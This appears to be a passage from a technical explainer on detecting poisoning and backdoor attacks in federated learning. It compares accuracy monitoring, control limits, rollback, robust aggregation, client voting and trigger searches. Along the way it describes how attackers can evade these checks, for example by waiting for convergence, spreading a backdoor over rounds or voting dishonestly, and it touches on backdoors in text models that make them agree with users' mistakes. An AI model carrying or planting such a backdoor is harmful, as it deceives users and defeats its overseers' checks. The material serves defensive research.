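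In practice, the operator would probably ask only some of the clients, and a random sample of 100 would include none of the 30 about 40% of the time. Sampling also adds noise. If individual clients' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over 100 clients has a standard error of 1 point, more than ten times the effect of the attack. Sending the old and new models to the same clients would remove much of this noise, but not the dilution.

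The choice of weights in the accuracy average matters when the affected clients have little data. If 1% of clients hold 0.1% of all examples and lose 30 points of accuracy, an average that counts every client equally falls by 0.3 points, while one weighted by examples falls by 0.03 points. Equal weights would make this attack easier to detect, but they would hide an attack on a few clients with large datasets.

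### Backdoors that do lower accuracy

All of this assumes that the attack doesn't change the model's predictions on other inputs, but a badly made backdoor does. The previous section described a malicious client with too few ordinary pictures, whose model called most inputs birds. Even a milder version of this fault would show up in validation accuracy. If a model with 90% accuracy and ten equal-sized classes starts to call 5% of its ordinary non-bird pictures birds, its accuracy falls by about 4 points.

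Such a loss of accuracy comes from the attacker's mistakes and doesn't measure how well the trigger works, so an attacker who trains more carefully can reduce it and keep the backdoor. Even ten simultaneous backdoors lowered accuracy by less than 1%, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered negligible because accuracy fluctuated during training anyway.

The timing of the attack can also lower accuracy. Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Technical Report*, planted backdoors around rounds 10, 15 and 20 in a model for handwritten digits that began to converge at about round 20. Accuracy usually dropped suddenly and then recovered gradually. The drop was worse when clients' data differed more. It was also larger, and recovery was slower, when the attacker spread the attack over several clients in successive rounds. The paper shows these drops only as curves for one simple dataset, so they give little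 idea of how large a drop to expect elsewhere.

An enlarged update causes a dip in validation accuracy early in training because honest clients are still making large changes in a common direction. Suppose there are ten equally weighted clients and a parameter that is currently 1.1 and should be 2.0. If all ten were honest, each would send +0.9, and the average would move the parameter to 2.0. But suppose one client is malicious and its own model also has the parameter at 2.0. To keep averaging from diluting that model, it multiplies its update by ten and sends +9.0. After averaging, its update adds 0.9 and the nine honest updates add another 0.81, so the parameter overshoots to 2.81. Near the end of training, there is little overshoot because the honest updates add almost nothing.

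An attacker can avoid a sudden dip by waiting until then. Backdoors that build up over many rounds from updates of ordinary size needn't cause a jump in any one round.

### What a dip tells the server

A sharp fall in accuracy from one round to the next, measured on the same examples, is good evidence that the latest combined update damaged the model. It doesn't identify the cause, because a backdoor, an availability attack, a software fault and an unusual group of honest clients can all produce the same fall. Liu and colleagues warn that clients with highly unbalanced data could trigger false alarms. Under secure aggregation, the server also can't trace the damage to a client.

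The probability that a dip in validation accuracy comes from an attack depends on how often attacks and honest rounds each cause dips. Suppose, using invented rates, that an attacker plants a backdoor in one round out of 1,000, that half of these attacks cause a dip, and that 1% of honest rounds cause one too. In 100,000 rounds, there would be 50 dips from backdoors and 999 from honest rounds. Fewer than 5% of dips would come from a backdoor, though a round with a dip would still be almost fifty times as likely to contain one as the average round. If honest dips were a hundred times rarer, about five in six dips would come from a backdoor. In practice, an operator would have to estimate the rate of honest dips from past training.

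The absence of a dip in validation accuracy is weak evidence that a round is safe. With the same numbers, a round without a dip has a 0.05% chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 0.1% before the operator checked. If the attacker has waited for the model to converge, checking may not lower the probability at all.

A later recovery in accuracy is no more reassuring, because the backdoor may or may not fade as accuracy returns. In one of Liu and colleagues' settings, a standard backdoor planted at round 11 worked on an average of 95.8% of triggered digits over the next ten rounds. In another, where some digits were more common than others, the average was 15.5%. Continued honest training usually restores ordinary accuracy in either case, so the server can't tell from the recovered score how well the backdoor still works. Reverting to the model from before the dip would discard everything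 added in that round, including any backdoor, but would keep a backdoor planted earlier without causing a dip.

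## How can a server tell that an availability attack is under way?

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to detect an availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues write in NIST's 2025 taxonomy that operators can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, because the attack makes these metrics much worse. Three years earlier, Shejwalkar and colleagues had argued that such an attack can go unnoticed for a long time. Their example is a model that would reach 85% accuracy after honest training but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. The operator has never seen the 85% model, so they may believe that 82% is the best the task allows.

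If a model scored 85% last week and scores 80% today on the same large validation set, the loss is obvious. But if the attacker has taken part since the first round, accuracy climbs to 80% and levels off, as it would in an ordinary training run. The operator can detect a loss from accuracy only by comparing it with another figure that shows what the model should have achieved.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), Fang and colleagues found that when their malicious clients attacked in every round, the global model's training error still fell until training converged, with no unusual rises. The final model was nevertheless worse than it would have been without the attack.

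### Where a reference can come from

The easiest reference to obtain is the model's own earlier accuracy, but it only shows what has changed since then. *GShield* (2025), a defence against targeted attacks, learns what normal updates look like during a few initial "safe rounds", in which it assumes that no client is malicious. Using early rounds as a reference for accuracy requires the same assumption. The comparison can also miss an attack that slows improvement without reversing it. A model that scored 70% in round 100 and 80% in round 1,000 seems to be doing well, even if honest clients would have brought it to 85%.

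Clients can supply a reference from their own data. In *CoSIFL* (2025), each client keeps some test data and a copy of its previous local model. It accepts a new global model if

$$a_{\text{global}} \ge a_{\text{local}}\,(1-C),$$

where $a$ is accuracy on the client's test data and $C$ is a tolerance. Otherwise it sends the server an alarm. With a local accuracy of 80% and a tolerance of 5%, the client would raise an alarm below 76%. This check should catch a sudden loss, but the local model started from an earlier global model, so a slow decline could lower both scores together. Malicious clients can also send false alarms. The server therefore needs to trust particular clients or require alarms from more clients than an attacker could plausibly control.

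A third option is to train a comparison model on trusted data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a defence in which the server builds such a model from its validation data and classifies a client as benign if the client's model aligns with it. The server can also compare accuracy. The global model should normally be at least as accurate as a model trained only by a small group of trusted clients, because the full federation has more data. If it is less accurate, the operator has a reason to investigate. But a comparison model trained on little data may be so weak that even a damaged global model is more accurate.

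Whether a server notices an availability attack can depend on which baseline it compares the model with. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, report that the older next-word model in Google's Gboard keyboard, which relied on counts of short word sequences, ranked the right word first 13.0% of the time. The federated model did so 16.4% of the time, about the same as a neural network trained on Google's servers with other data. If an attack had held the federated model to 14.5%, the model would still have beaten the older one and looked like a success. Only the comparison with the server-trained network would have revealed the shortfall.

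### A control limit on validation loss

Once the operator has a reference, they have to decide how large a deviation should raise an alarm. Validation loss is often more sensitive than accuracy. Under cross-entropy, the loss on one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If an attack lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still correct and accuracy doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

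Factories have long solved a similar problem with control charts, which plot a measurement over time between limits that it should rarely cross by chance. According to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, American practice typically puts the limits three standard deviations from the mean. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, 0.135% of them will exceed the upper limit by chance. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* calculates that 0.27% will fall outside the two limits, or about one false alarm per 370 points. An operator watching for damage needs only the upper limit on loss, which gives about one false alarm per 740 rounds.

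Suppose a nearly finished model has a mean validation loss of 0.500 over recent rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The usual upper limit is then

$$0.500+3\times 0.010=0.530 .$$

Even with no attack, a training run of 3,000 rounds, like the Japanese Gboard run, would cross this limit about four times, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of mild attacks. The table assumes that chance variation is independent between rounds.

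| Upper limit | False alarms expected in 3,000 rounds | Average wait if an attack raises loss by 0.02 | Average wait if an attack raises loss by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.530 | 4 | 6 rounds | 1 round |
| 0.541 | 0.06 | 56 rounds | 1 round |

Real losses may not follow a normal distribution. NIST gives an example of a skewed distribution with a 0.9% risk of crossing the upper limit by chance. At that rate, 3,000 rounds would produce about 27 false alarms. Successive rounds also aren't independent, because each model starts from the previous one and the operator scores them on the same examples. An operator would do better to set the limit from honest training runs of the same task than from the normal distribution.

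Points inside the limits can still show that something is wrong if they form a pattern. With no attack, the losses in eight consecutive rounds should all be above the mean only one time in 256, so an operator could treat such a run as a second kind of alarm. This would catch some attacks too mild to cross the limit, but it would add about six false alarms over 3,000 rounds.

Loss also falls during normal training, steeply at first, so an operator has to compare each round with an expected curve or keep recalculating the mean from recent rounds. If the operator recalculates, a slow attack can escape detection because it raises the mean and the limit along with the loss.

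### Rollback

After an alarm, the operator can roll back the model, which means discarding the damaged version and resuming training from an earlier one. Google's system could support this because it stored the combined model and its metrics after every round. Phones didn't use the new model for predictions until training was over and live tests had compared it with other models. An availability attack that the operator noticed before release would therefore waste training time but not affect users.

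The operator should usually roll back further than the last round without an alarm. If a mild attack takes six rounds on average to cross the control limit, the models from those six rounds already contain some damage. Rolling back further is safer but discards more of the honest clients' work.

Rollback leaves the malicious clients in the system, so its value depends on how often they take part. If one attacks every 200 rounds and the operator discards ten rounds each time, about 5% of the training is wasted. If one takes part in nearly every round, the operator has no good version of the model to return to.

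Fang and colleagues tested a related strategy on a neural network that read handwritten digits. Instead of keeping the last model, the server kept the one with the lowest error from any round. They let the server choose by error on the test data, an advantage a real server wouldn't have. With three aggregation rules designed to resist attacks, the chosen model's error rate was still 83%, 100% and 590% higher than without an attack, because every round had been under attack.

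Researchers are also trying to remove only the malicious clients' contributions. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) proposes a way to do this without retraining from scratch. But the operator first has to know which clients to remove, and may have no record of individual updates to check. Google's system, for example, combined updates in memory and never stored each phone's update, so that nobody could steal it.

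### Aggregation rules that limit the damage

The server can also reduce the harm in each round by replacing the plain average. Suppose six honest clients send updates of +0.1, +0.2, +0.3, +0.4, +0.6 and +0.8 for one parameter, which average +0.4. A seventh, malicious client sends −8. The plain average of all seven is −0.8, so the model moves the wrong way. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe several rules that would prevent this:

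- **Median.** The server sorts the values and takes the middle one, here +0.3. Sending −800 instead of −8 would make no difference.
- **Trimmed mean.** The server drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values and averages the rest, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients it expects. With $m=1$, it drops −8 and +0.8 and gets +0.32.
- **Krum.** The server keeps one client's whole update and discards all the others. For each of the $n$ updates, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-m-2$ nearest ones, and it picks the update with the lowest total. Here each update has four neighbours to count. The total for +0.3 is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.15, the lowest of the seven, while the total for −8 is about 272.

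Norm bounding, which Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend, keeps every update but shrinks the large ones. The norm is an update's length across all its parameters, so the update (3, 4) has a norm of 5. If the limit is 1, the server divides this update by 5 and uses (0.6, 0.8). In the seven-client example, −8 becomes −1 and the average is +0.2. The attacker still slows the model's training but can no longer reverse it.

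Some of these rules harm the model even when every client is honest. Suppose only two of the seven clients have photographs of trucks, and one parameter matters only for trucks. Those two send +0.7 and the other five send 0. The median is 0, and Krum also picks 0, so the model learns nothing about trucks from this round. The table compares the two examples with accuracies that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured with no attack, on non-IID CIFAR-10 photographs split among 1,000 clients.

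| Rule | Step with one malicious client | Step for the truck parameter | CIFAR-10 accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.80 | +0.20 | 86.6% |
| Median | +0.30 | 0 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | +0.32 | +0.14 | 86.6% |
| Krum | +0.30 | 0 | 46.9% |
| Norm bounding | +0.20 | +0.20 | 86.6% |

Krum lowered accuracy by almost 40 points, while data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered it by 1.5 points under plain averaging in the same paper. Most of Krum's loss comes from using a single client's update. Multi-Krum, which repeats Krum's selection several times and averages the chosen updates, reached 86.2% accuracy.

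Krum also takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this prohibitive and favour norm bounding, which protected the model about as well at realistic shares of malicious clients and takes about as much computation as plain averaging. In one longer test, however, norm bounding lost a little under 5 points of accuracy after 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending altered updates, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost none. A control limit recalculated from recent rounds could easily miss a decline that slow.

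Secure aggregation obstructs all of these rules because it prevents the server from inspecting or adjusting individual updates. Google's system offers a partial way around this. The cryptography required too much computation beyond a few hundred phones, so the server ran it separately on groups of phones and then added up the groups' totals, which it could see. In principle, a server could take the median of the group averages instead. With groups of 100, if 0.01% of clients were malicious, about 1% of groups would contain one. If 1% were malicious, 63% of groups would contain one, and the median would no longer protect the model.

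### Testing the model with and without an update

None of these rules checks whether an update makes the model better or worse. Fang and colleagues proposed two tests that do, using a small validation set on the server. For each client, the server computes a global model $A$ from all the updates and a global model $B$ from all except that client's. It then calculates either

$$E_A-E_B \quad\text{or}\quad L_A-L_B ,$$

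where $E$ is the error rate and $L$ the loss on the validation set. A large positive value means that the client's update made the model worse. The server discards the $c$ updates with the largest values, where $c$ is the highest number of malicious clients it expects, and combines the rest.

In the seven-client example, suppose the parameter is currently 1.6, its best value is 2.0, and the loss is the squared distance from 2.0. The plain average of all seven updates moves the parameter to 0.8, where the loss is 1.44. Without the malicious client, the parameter would move to 2.0, where the loss is zero, so that client's impact is +1.44. Without the honest client that sent +0.8, the parameter would move to 0.53, where the loss is 2.15. That client's impact is −0.71, which means its update lowered the loss.

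The paper tested these checks on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a validation set of 100 images. The checks ran on top of a protective aggregation rule, and the attacker tailored the malicious updates to a particular rule. The table gives error rates.

| Server's rule | Rule the attack was designed for | No attack | Attack, no check | Error check | Loss check | Both checks |
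|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |
| Median | Krum | 13% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The loss check completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean, while the error check barely helped. With 100 validation images, the error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one client in 100 often changes none of the model's answers. The loss responds to much smaller changes, which probably explains the difference.

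Under Krum, the error rate was 48% even with both checks, probably because the test leaves out only one client at a time. If several malicious clients send similar updates and Krum picks one of them, removing it lets Krum pick another, and the loss hardly changes. In the last row, every check made the result worse. Fang and colleagues attribute such cases to the removal of honest clients, which is always a risk because the server discards $c$ updates even when they are harmless. They add that the checks slow learning from new data, since an update based on new data can look harmful on an old validation set.

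For these checks, the server also needs each client's individual update and must score an extra model per client. This is manageable for 100 clients but much harder for the 6,500 phones in one Gboard round. Zhang and colleagues warn that researchers typically test defences in isolation against a limited set of attacks, so it is also uncertain how well the checks would withstand other attacks.

### Telling an attack from an honest fault

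A rise in loss can come from an untargeted attack or from a system failure that happens to corrupt updates, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a detector can't distinguish the two. The operator may at first respond to both by rolling back or excluding updates, but needs to know the cause to stop it from recurring. Three non-malicious causes are worth checking first.

Accuracy can also fall because of data drift, a change in what users do. The operator can check for drift by scoring an old model and the new one on the same fresh data. Suppose both models scored 85% last month. If both now score 80%, the data have probably become harder. If the old model still scores 85% and the new one scores 80%, something went wrong in training. The data also vary over the day. Bonawitz and colleagues found that the number of participating devices varied fourfold over 24 hours in a mainly American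 population. Comparing a round with others from the same time of day avoids some false alarms.

A server learning rate that is too high can also ruin a model, even when every client is honest. Suppose that at a rate of 1, the honest average would bring a parameter to its best value in one round. At a rate of 2.5, each round leaves the parameter on the other side of that value and 1.5 times as far away. To tell this problem from an attack, the operator can restart from a saved model with a lower rate. With honest clients and a rate of 0.5, the distance halves each round. If malicious updates have reversed the average, as in the example with −8, a lower rate slows the damage but the model still moves the wrong way.

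Faulty clients are harder to rule out. Phones in Google's system reported their phone model, operating system, software version and errors, without identifying the user, and automatic monitors raised alerts when these reports changed substantially. The system also recorded the steps each phone completed. A phone that finished training but failed to upload its result pointed to a network problem, while one that failed as soon as training began pointed to a problem with the model being trained. Between 6% and 10% of phones normally dropped out of a round, so a much higher rate would suggest a fault. If the trouble began with a software release and affects only phones running it, a bug is more likely than an attack.

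Client updates may show what kind of corruption occurred. In *Abnormal Local Clustering in Federated Learning* (2022), clients with noisy images formed a different cluster from clients with wrong labels. This could help an operator find the problem, but it doesn't show whether a client is malicious, because an honest client can have wrong labels and an attacker can add noise. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* observes that existing detectors often classify benign clients as malicious, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together.

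Verifying the software narrows the possible causes further. Google used Android's remote attestation, which helps confirm that a genuine device is running the genuine app. If verified phones send harmful updates, the cause is less likely to be altered software and more likely to be bad data or an ordinary bug.

Institutions that train a model together know who the other participants are, but may lack a shared record of the training. *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (2026) reports that each research facility monitors only the jobs on its own machines, so no single party can reconstruct a whole training run or trace a failure to its source. It calls for a standard record of each round, including who took part, where each update came from and how long communication took. *Flower Hub* (2026), a platform for testing federated learning, already tracks running times,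 memory use and communication costs, but each application decides which measures of the model to report, such as loss, overall accuracy or accuracy by class.

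## Which tests of the model's behaviour can expose a targeted attack?

An average dilutes the effect of a targeted attack, so a test for one has to measure something narrower. To score a class or a group of clients separately, the defender needs labelled examples of the inputs under attack. Clients can also validate the model on their own data, which may include examples that the server lacks. Searching for an unknown trigger requires no triggered examples, but it works only if the defender has correctly guessed what kind of trigger to look for.

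### Scores by class and slice

A source-to-target label flip is the easiest targeted attack to find, because every validation set contains the attacked class. In *FLShield*, Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) ran such attacks with 40% of clients malicious and a server that took the plain average of the updates. For comparison, they trained models with every malicious update removed.

| Flipped labels | Overall accuracy, updates removed | Overall accuracy, attacked | Recall, updates removed | Recall, attacked |
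|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars to trucks (CIFAR-10) | 78.8% | 76.2% | 83.6% | 50.7% |
| Coats to shirts (Fashion-MNIST) | 87.8% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 36.9% |
| 5s to 3s (E-MNIST) | 99.4% | 96.0% | 99.3% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points and recall for cars by 33.

Scoring by class also helps when there are many classes. In the earlier example with 10,000 validation pictures and 100 equal classes, an attack that lowered one class's recall by 30 points had only a 44% chance of being detected from overall accuracy. Suppose that, of the 100 pictures in that class, the new model gets 32 wrong that the old model got right, and 2 right that the old model got wrong. If the models were equally good on this class, a split at least this lopsided against the new model would occur about once in 29 million comparisons.

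However, 100 classes require 100 comparisons, and each can raise a false alarm. If the operator accepts a 5% risk for each comparison, about five undamaged classes will look damaged every time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of comparisons. In the table, a loss is a picture that only the old model got right, and a gain is one that only the new model got right. If neither model is better, the probability that $k$ such pictures are all losses is $1/2^k$. The second column assumes that the comparisons are independent.

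| Slices compared | Chance of any false alarm at 5% each | Corrected limit per slice | Losses needed, with no gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 8 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.05% | 11 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.005% | 15 |

The test can still detect an attack that damages a class badly after the correction. Even if the operator compared 100 classes in each of 3,000 rounds, 23 losses without a gain would be enough to raise an alarm, and this attack causes about 30.

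Testing each slice separately is much less sensitive when the slices are small. To catch an attack on green cars, an operator might divide the pictures by class, colour and setting. Ten classes, twelve colours and ten settings make 1,200 slices, with about eight pictures each in a set of 10,000. An alarm would require 15 new errors, so neither an average slice nor the five green cars could trigger one.

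The operator can recover some of this sensitivity by looking at which wrong answers the model gives. If an unpoisoned model calls a car a bird 1% of the time, the chance that it does so for at least four of five green cars is about one in 20 million. Checking nine possible wrong answers on each of 1,200 slices takes 10,800 comparisons, so the corrected limit is about one in 216,000. The test would therefore raise an alarm if the model called four of the five green cars birds, but not if it called three of them birds. It still depends on someone having thought to sort the cars by colour.

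Testing by groups of clients involves the same trade-off. An operator can compare accuracy across regions or dialects, using secure aggregation to add up each group's correct answers without revealing any one client's score. But the groups have to match the clients the attack targets. Sun and colleagues attacked the 7s of 30 chosen writers, and a division by region would probably scatter those writers across groups. If the operator instead compared all 3,383 writers individually, one writer would have to lose 17 correct answers to stand out, but a writer has only about ten 7s.

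None of these scores can reveal a trigger that is missing from the validation data, such as a secret sticker.

### Clients as validators

Clients collectively hold far more varied data than the server, so some defences ask them to test the model. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients vote on the model. After each round, the server sends the new global model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with a series of recently accepted models. Each client runs all of them on its own data and measures, for every class, how often each model mislabels examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. With ten classes, this gives 20 error rates per model.

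The client then calculates how much each rate changed from one model to the next. Suppose the client has 200 pictures, and the last accepted model mislabels three cars while the new one mislabels seven. The rate for mislabelled cars has risen from 1.5% to 3.5% of all the pictures. If that rate normally changes by half a percentage point, the increase is suspicious.

The client treats the 20 changes as a single point and calculates that point's local outlier factor, which compares the point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. The client votes to reject the model if the factor is higher than the average for recent accepted models. If at least five of the ten clients vote to reject, the server discards the round and keeps the old model. The clients vote only on the global model, so the method works with secure aggregation.

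In the CIFAR-10 tests, one malicious client used model replacement to make the model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds. None of the validating clients had such pictures, so they could detect the attack only through its side effects on other inputs. Andreina and colleagues report that BaFFLe can detect all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 5%, but the result depended heavily on how many earlier models the clients compared. The table gives results for votes by clients alone, when the server held the largest share of the data.

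| Earlier models compared | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | CIFAR-10: false alarms | FEMNIST: attacks missed | FEMNIST: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.7% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper chose 20 after seeing these results. An operator with a new task would have to find a suitable number without knowing which rounds contained attacks. The samples are small, since the paper describes three attacks in each of five runs, or at most 15 per setting. The FEMNIST attack relabelled a whole class, so detecting it is little evidence that backdoors would be detected.

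A false alarm rate of 2.1% is tolerable here because each false alarm wastes only one round. When only the server judged the model, the false alarm rate was 11.4% in the same CIFAR-10 setting. However, comparing 20 models meant sending each validating client about 200 MB, which compression should reduce to 20 MB, according to the paper.

The experiments used a single enlarged update that changed the model suddenly. The paper does not test a backdoor that builds up from many ordinary-sized updates, which would change the error rates less in any one round. Each accepted model would also become part of the standard for judging the next.

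### Dishonest voters

Malicious clients can vote to accept a poisoned model or to reject an honest one. Suppose ten clients vote and five votes are enough to reject a model. If three of the clients are malicious and always accept, five of the seven honest clients would have to notice an attack to block it. If five are malicious, they could reject every honest model and stop training. With a higher threshold, it would take more malicious clients to stop training, but more honest clients would have to notice a poisoned model to reject it.

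Honest voters also make mistakes because their data differ. When the attacker prepared the update to look normal on the attacker's own data, up to half of the voters misjudged it. From this, Andreina and colleagues estimate that a vote among ten clients can tolerate about three malicious ones. If 10% of all clients are malicious, ten clients chosen at random will include four or more malicious ones in 1.3% of rounds, rising to 12% of rounds if 20% are malicious.

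BaFFLe discards the whole round when it detects an attack, so frequent attacks are also a problem. If 10% of 100 clients are malicious and ten take part in each round, about two thirds of rounds include at least one malicious client, and successful detection would discard most of the training. If only 0.1% of clients are malicious and 50 take part in each round, few rounds would be affected.

### Step by step through FLShield

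FLShield has clients validate smaller combinations of updates, so the server can keep the honest ones from a round under attack:

1. The selected clients train as usual and send their updates to the server.
2. Around each update, the server builds a blended model. By default, a quarter of the blend comes from that update and three quarters from others that point in a similar direction. In a large system, the server can instead average clusters of similar updates.
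3. Validating clients measure how each blended model changes the loss on every class.
4. The server removes reports that differ sharply from the rest and averages the others.
5. It ranks the blended models by their worst class and keeps the top half.
6. It shrinks any oversized updates behind the chosen models and averages them into the new global model.

Blending clients' models protects privacy, since a validator who received one client's model could try to reconstruct that client's data from it. Blending also evens out the peculiarities of a single client's data. The defence failed when validators tested the unblended models.

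For class $i$, the validator calculates the average of

$$L(G;x,y)-L(E;x,y)$$

over its examples of that class, where $L$ is the loss, $G$ the previous global model and $E$ the blended one. A positive value means that $E$ is better. Here are two blended models with invented values:

| Model | Trucks | Birds | Cars | Mean | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.020 | +0.01 |
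| B | +0.10 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.023 | −0.15 |

B has the higher mean, although it damages the recognition of cars. Ranking by the worst class puts A first. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, ranking by the mean instead of the worst class lowered recall for the attacked class from 83.6% to 73.0%.

Using accuracy instead of loss weakened the defence more. Recall for the attacked class was 25.3%, compared with 88.7% using loss, and 26% of malicious blended models passed the check, compared with none using loss. Fang and colleagues' checks also detected damage with loss that they missed with accuracy.

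With 40% of clients malicious, the version of FLShield with one blend per client detected every malicious update in a label-flipping attack and a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, but it also rejected 13% of honest updates. In a separate test with green cars as the trigger, the attack success rate was 100% under plain averaging and 0% under FLShield.

FLShield can detect these backdoors without testing on triggered pictures because a client that spends part of its training on triggered pictures improves less on ordinary ones. Kabir and colleagues found that malicious models trained on very few triggered examples could pass the filter, but their backdoors hardly worked. This depends on the attack and the settings, so it isn't guaranteed.

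The 13% understates the cost when attackers are rare, because the filter keeps half of the blended models whether or not anyone is attacking. If a share $f$ of the updates is malicious and the filter ranks all of them last, it still rejects a share

$$\frac{0.5-f}{1-f}$$

of the honest updates. At 40% malicious, this is about 17%. At 0.1%, it is almost half, in every round. An operator who expects few attackers would be discarding a great deal of honest work, and possibly the clients with the most unusual data.

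FLShield depends on filtering out dishonest reports from validators. Without the filter, malicious validators reduced the detection rate for label flipping from 100% to 10%. With it, the rate stayed between 90% and 100% in tests where the attackers knew how the defence worked. The filter relies on honest reports resembling one another, and scoring by class makes this more likely. In a non-IID test, the average distance between validators' reports was almost the same whether their dominant classes differed (0.0128) or matched (0.0126).

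The server can test the clients' models itself instead of relying on voters. In *FL-CLEANER*, Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) run a small set of known inputs through each client's model and record the values inside the network. A second network, trained to reproduce normal values, reproduces abnormal ones badly, and the server treats large errors as a warning. Ben Ghali and colleagues report misclassifying fewer than 1% of honest clients, even when there is no attack. Their experiments cover only handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, and the server needs access to each client's model and some data of its own.

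The evidence for BaFFLe, FLShield and FL-CLEANER comes from the people who designed them. The 2025 benchmark by Dao and colleagues compares six detectors but includes none of these three.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A defender who has ordinary pictures but no triggered ones can try to compute the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the classic method, which was developed for models with a single owner. If a small sticker makes the model label any picture as a bird, then some small change to the pixels must make it label every picture as a bird. In an unpoisoned model, the same result should require a much larger change.

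For each possible answer $t$, the method looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that says where to apply it:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_x \ell\bigl(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\bigr)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the original pixel remains, and at 1 the pattern replaces it. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when the model $f$ answers $t$ for the altered pictures, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the picture. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The defender starts from a random mask and pattern and improves both in small steps, as training improves a model's parameters.

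After one search per class, the defender compares the mask sizes. Suppose the mask size is 12 for birds and 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90 for the other classes. The median is 73.5, and the median distance from it is 7.5. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826 converts it to the scale of a standard deviation, giving 11.1. The bird mask is 61.5 below the median, which is 5.5 times this scaled distance. Neural Cleanse treats anything above 2 as an outlier, so it would flag "bird" and provide a pattern to test.

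This works if the trigger is small and looks much the same in every picture. Green paint covers much of a car, and which pixels it covers depends on the car's shape and position, so no single mask and pattern turns every picture into a picture of a green car. When a backdoor targets rare inputs, such as pictures of one airline's planes, the trigger is more or less the whole picture.

The search can also find small patterns that cause errors in models that haven't been poisoned. Such a pattern is a real weakness, but nobody planted it, and excluding clients won't remove it.

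### Trigger searches in 2026

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) applies the search to individual updates in learning without a server, where each participant exchanges models with a few neighbours. Its defence, ARGUS, searches for a trigger in every model a participant receives. If the best pattern found changes enough answers on a small private validation set, the participant asks the sender's other neighbours what they found.

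The second step is necessary because of non-IID data. A participant with mostly pictures of birds returns a model that is biased towards "bird", and a neighbour searching for a trigger may mistake this bias for a backdoor. But each search depends on the searcher's own pictures, so different neighbours tend to find different, random-looking patterns in such a model. If there is a real trigger, the patterns they find resemble it and one another. ARGUS therefore rejects a model only if enough neighbours have found similar patterns.

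Biswas and colleagues report that ARGUS reduced attack success from over 70% to below 7% on three image datasets, while its accuracy stayed within 5 points of that of a defence that knew who the attackers were. Without the comparison between neighbours, the search rejected so many honest models that accuracy fell sharply as the participants' data differed more.

The main tests used triggers that formed a small, connected patch. ARGUS also needs enough honest neighbours around every participant, and it assumes that all attackers share one trigger. A federated server could ask several clients to search the same update, but this would expose the update to them and be incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation.

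### Open-ended text

Triggers and their target outputs are both harder to search for in text than in images. A program can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but words have no intermediate values. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion possible three-word triggers. Optimisation can narrow the search without trying them all, but it needs a target output to optimise towards.

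For a classifier with ten labels, the defender can run ten searches, one for each target. The defender can't search every possible target for a model that writes free text, because there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 words from the same vocabulary, and many of them could serve the attacker equally well. The attacker's goal also may not be a particular sentence. For example, a backdoor could make the model agree with a user's mistake whenever a certain phrase appears, and the model's answer would be different each time. The defender would have to think of measuring agreement before searching for that backdoor.

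Class-based validation also stops working, because free text has no classes. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that extending FLShield to text generation would be challenging.

### Planting a harmless task

*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) proposes a test in which the server assigns random labels to unrelated pictures and trains the global model on them before sending it out. The server then checks how clients' training affects what the model learned from these pictures. The pictures are out-of-distribution data, meaning that they come from a different source than the main task's data. The server needs neither a trigger nor any data that resemble the clients' data.

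An honest client's training tends to make the model forget the random labels on the unrelated pictures, while training in a backdoor tends to preserve the label that the backdoor targets. When clients return their models, the server scores each model on these pictures, separately for each label. It excludes any client whose model scores above a threshold on any label.

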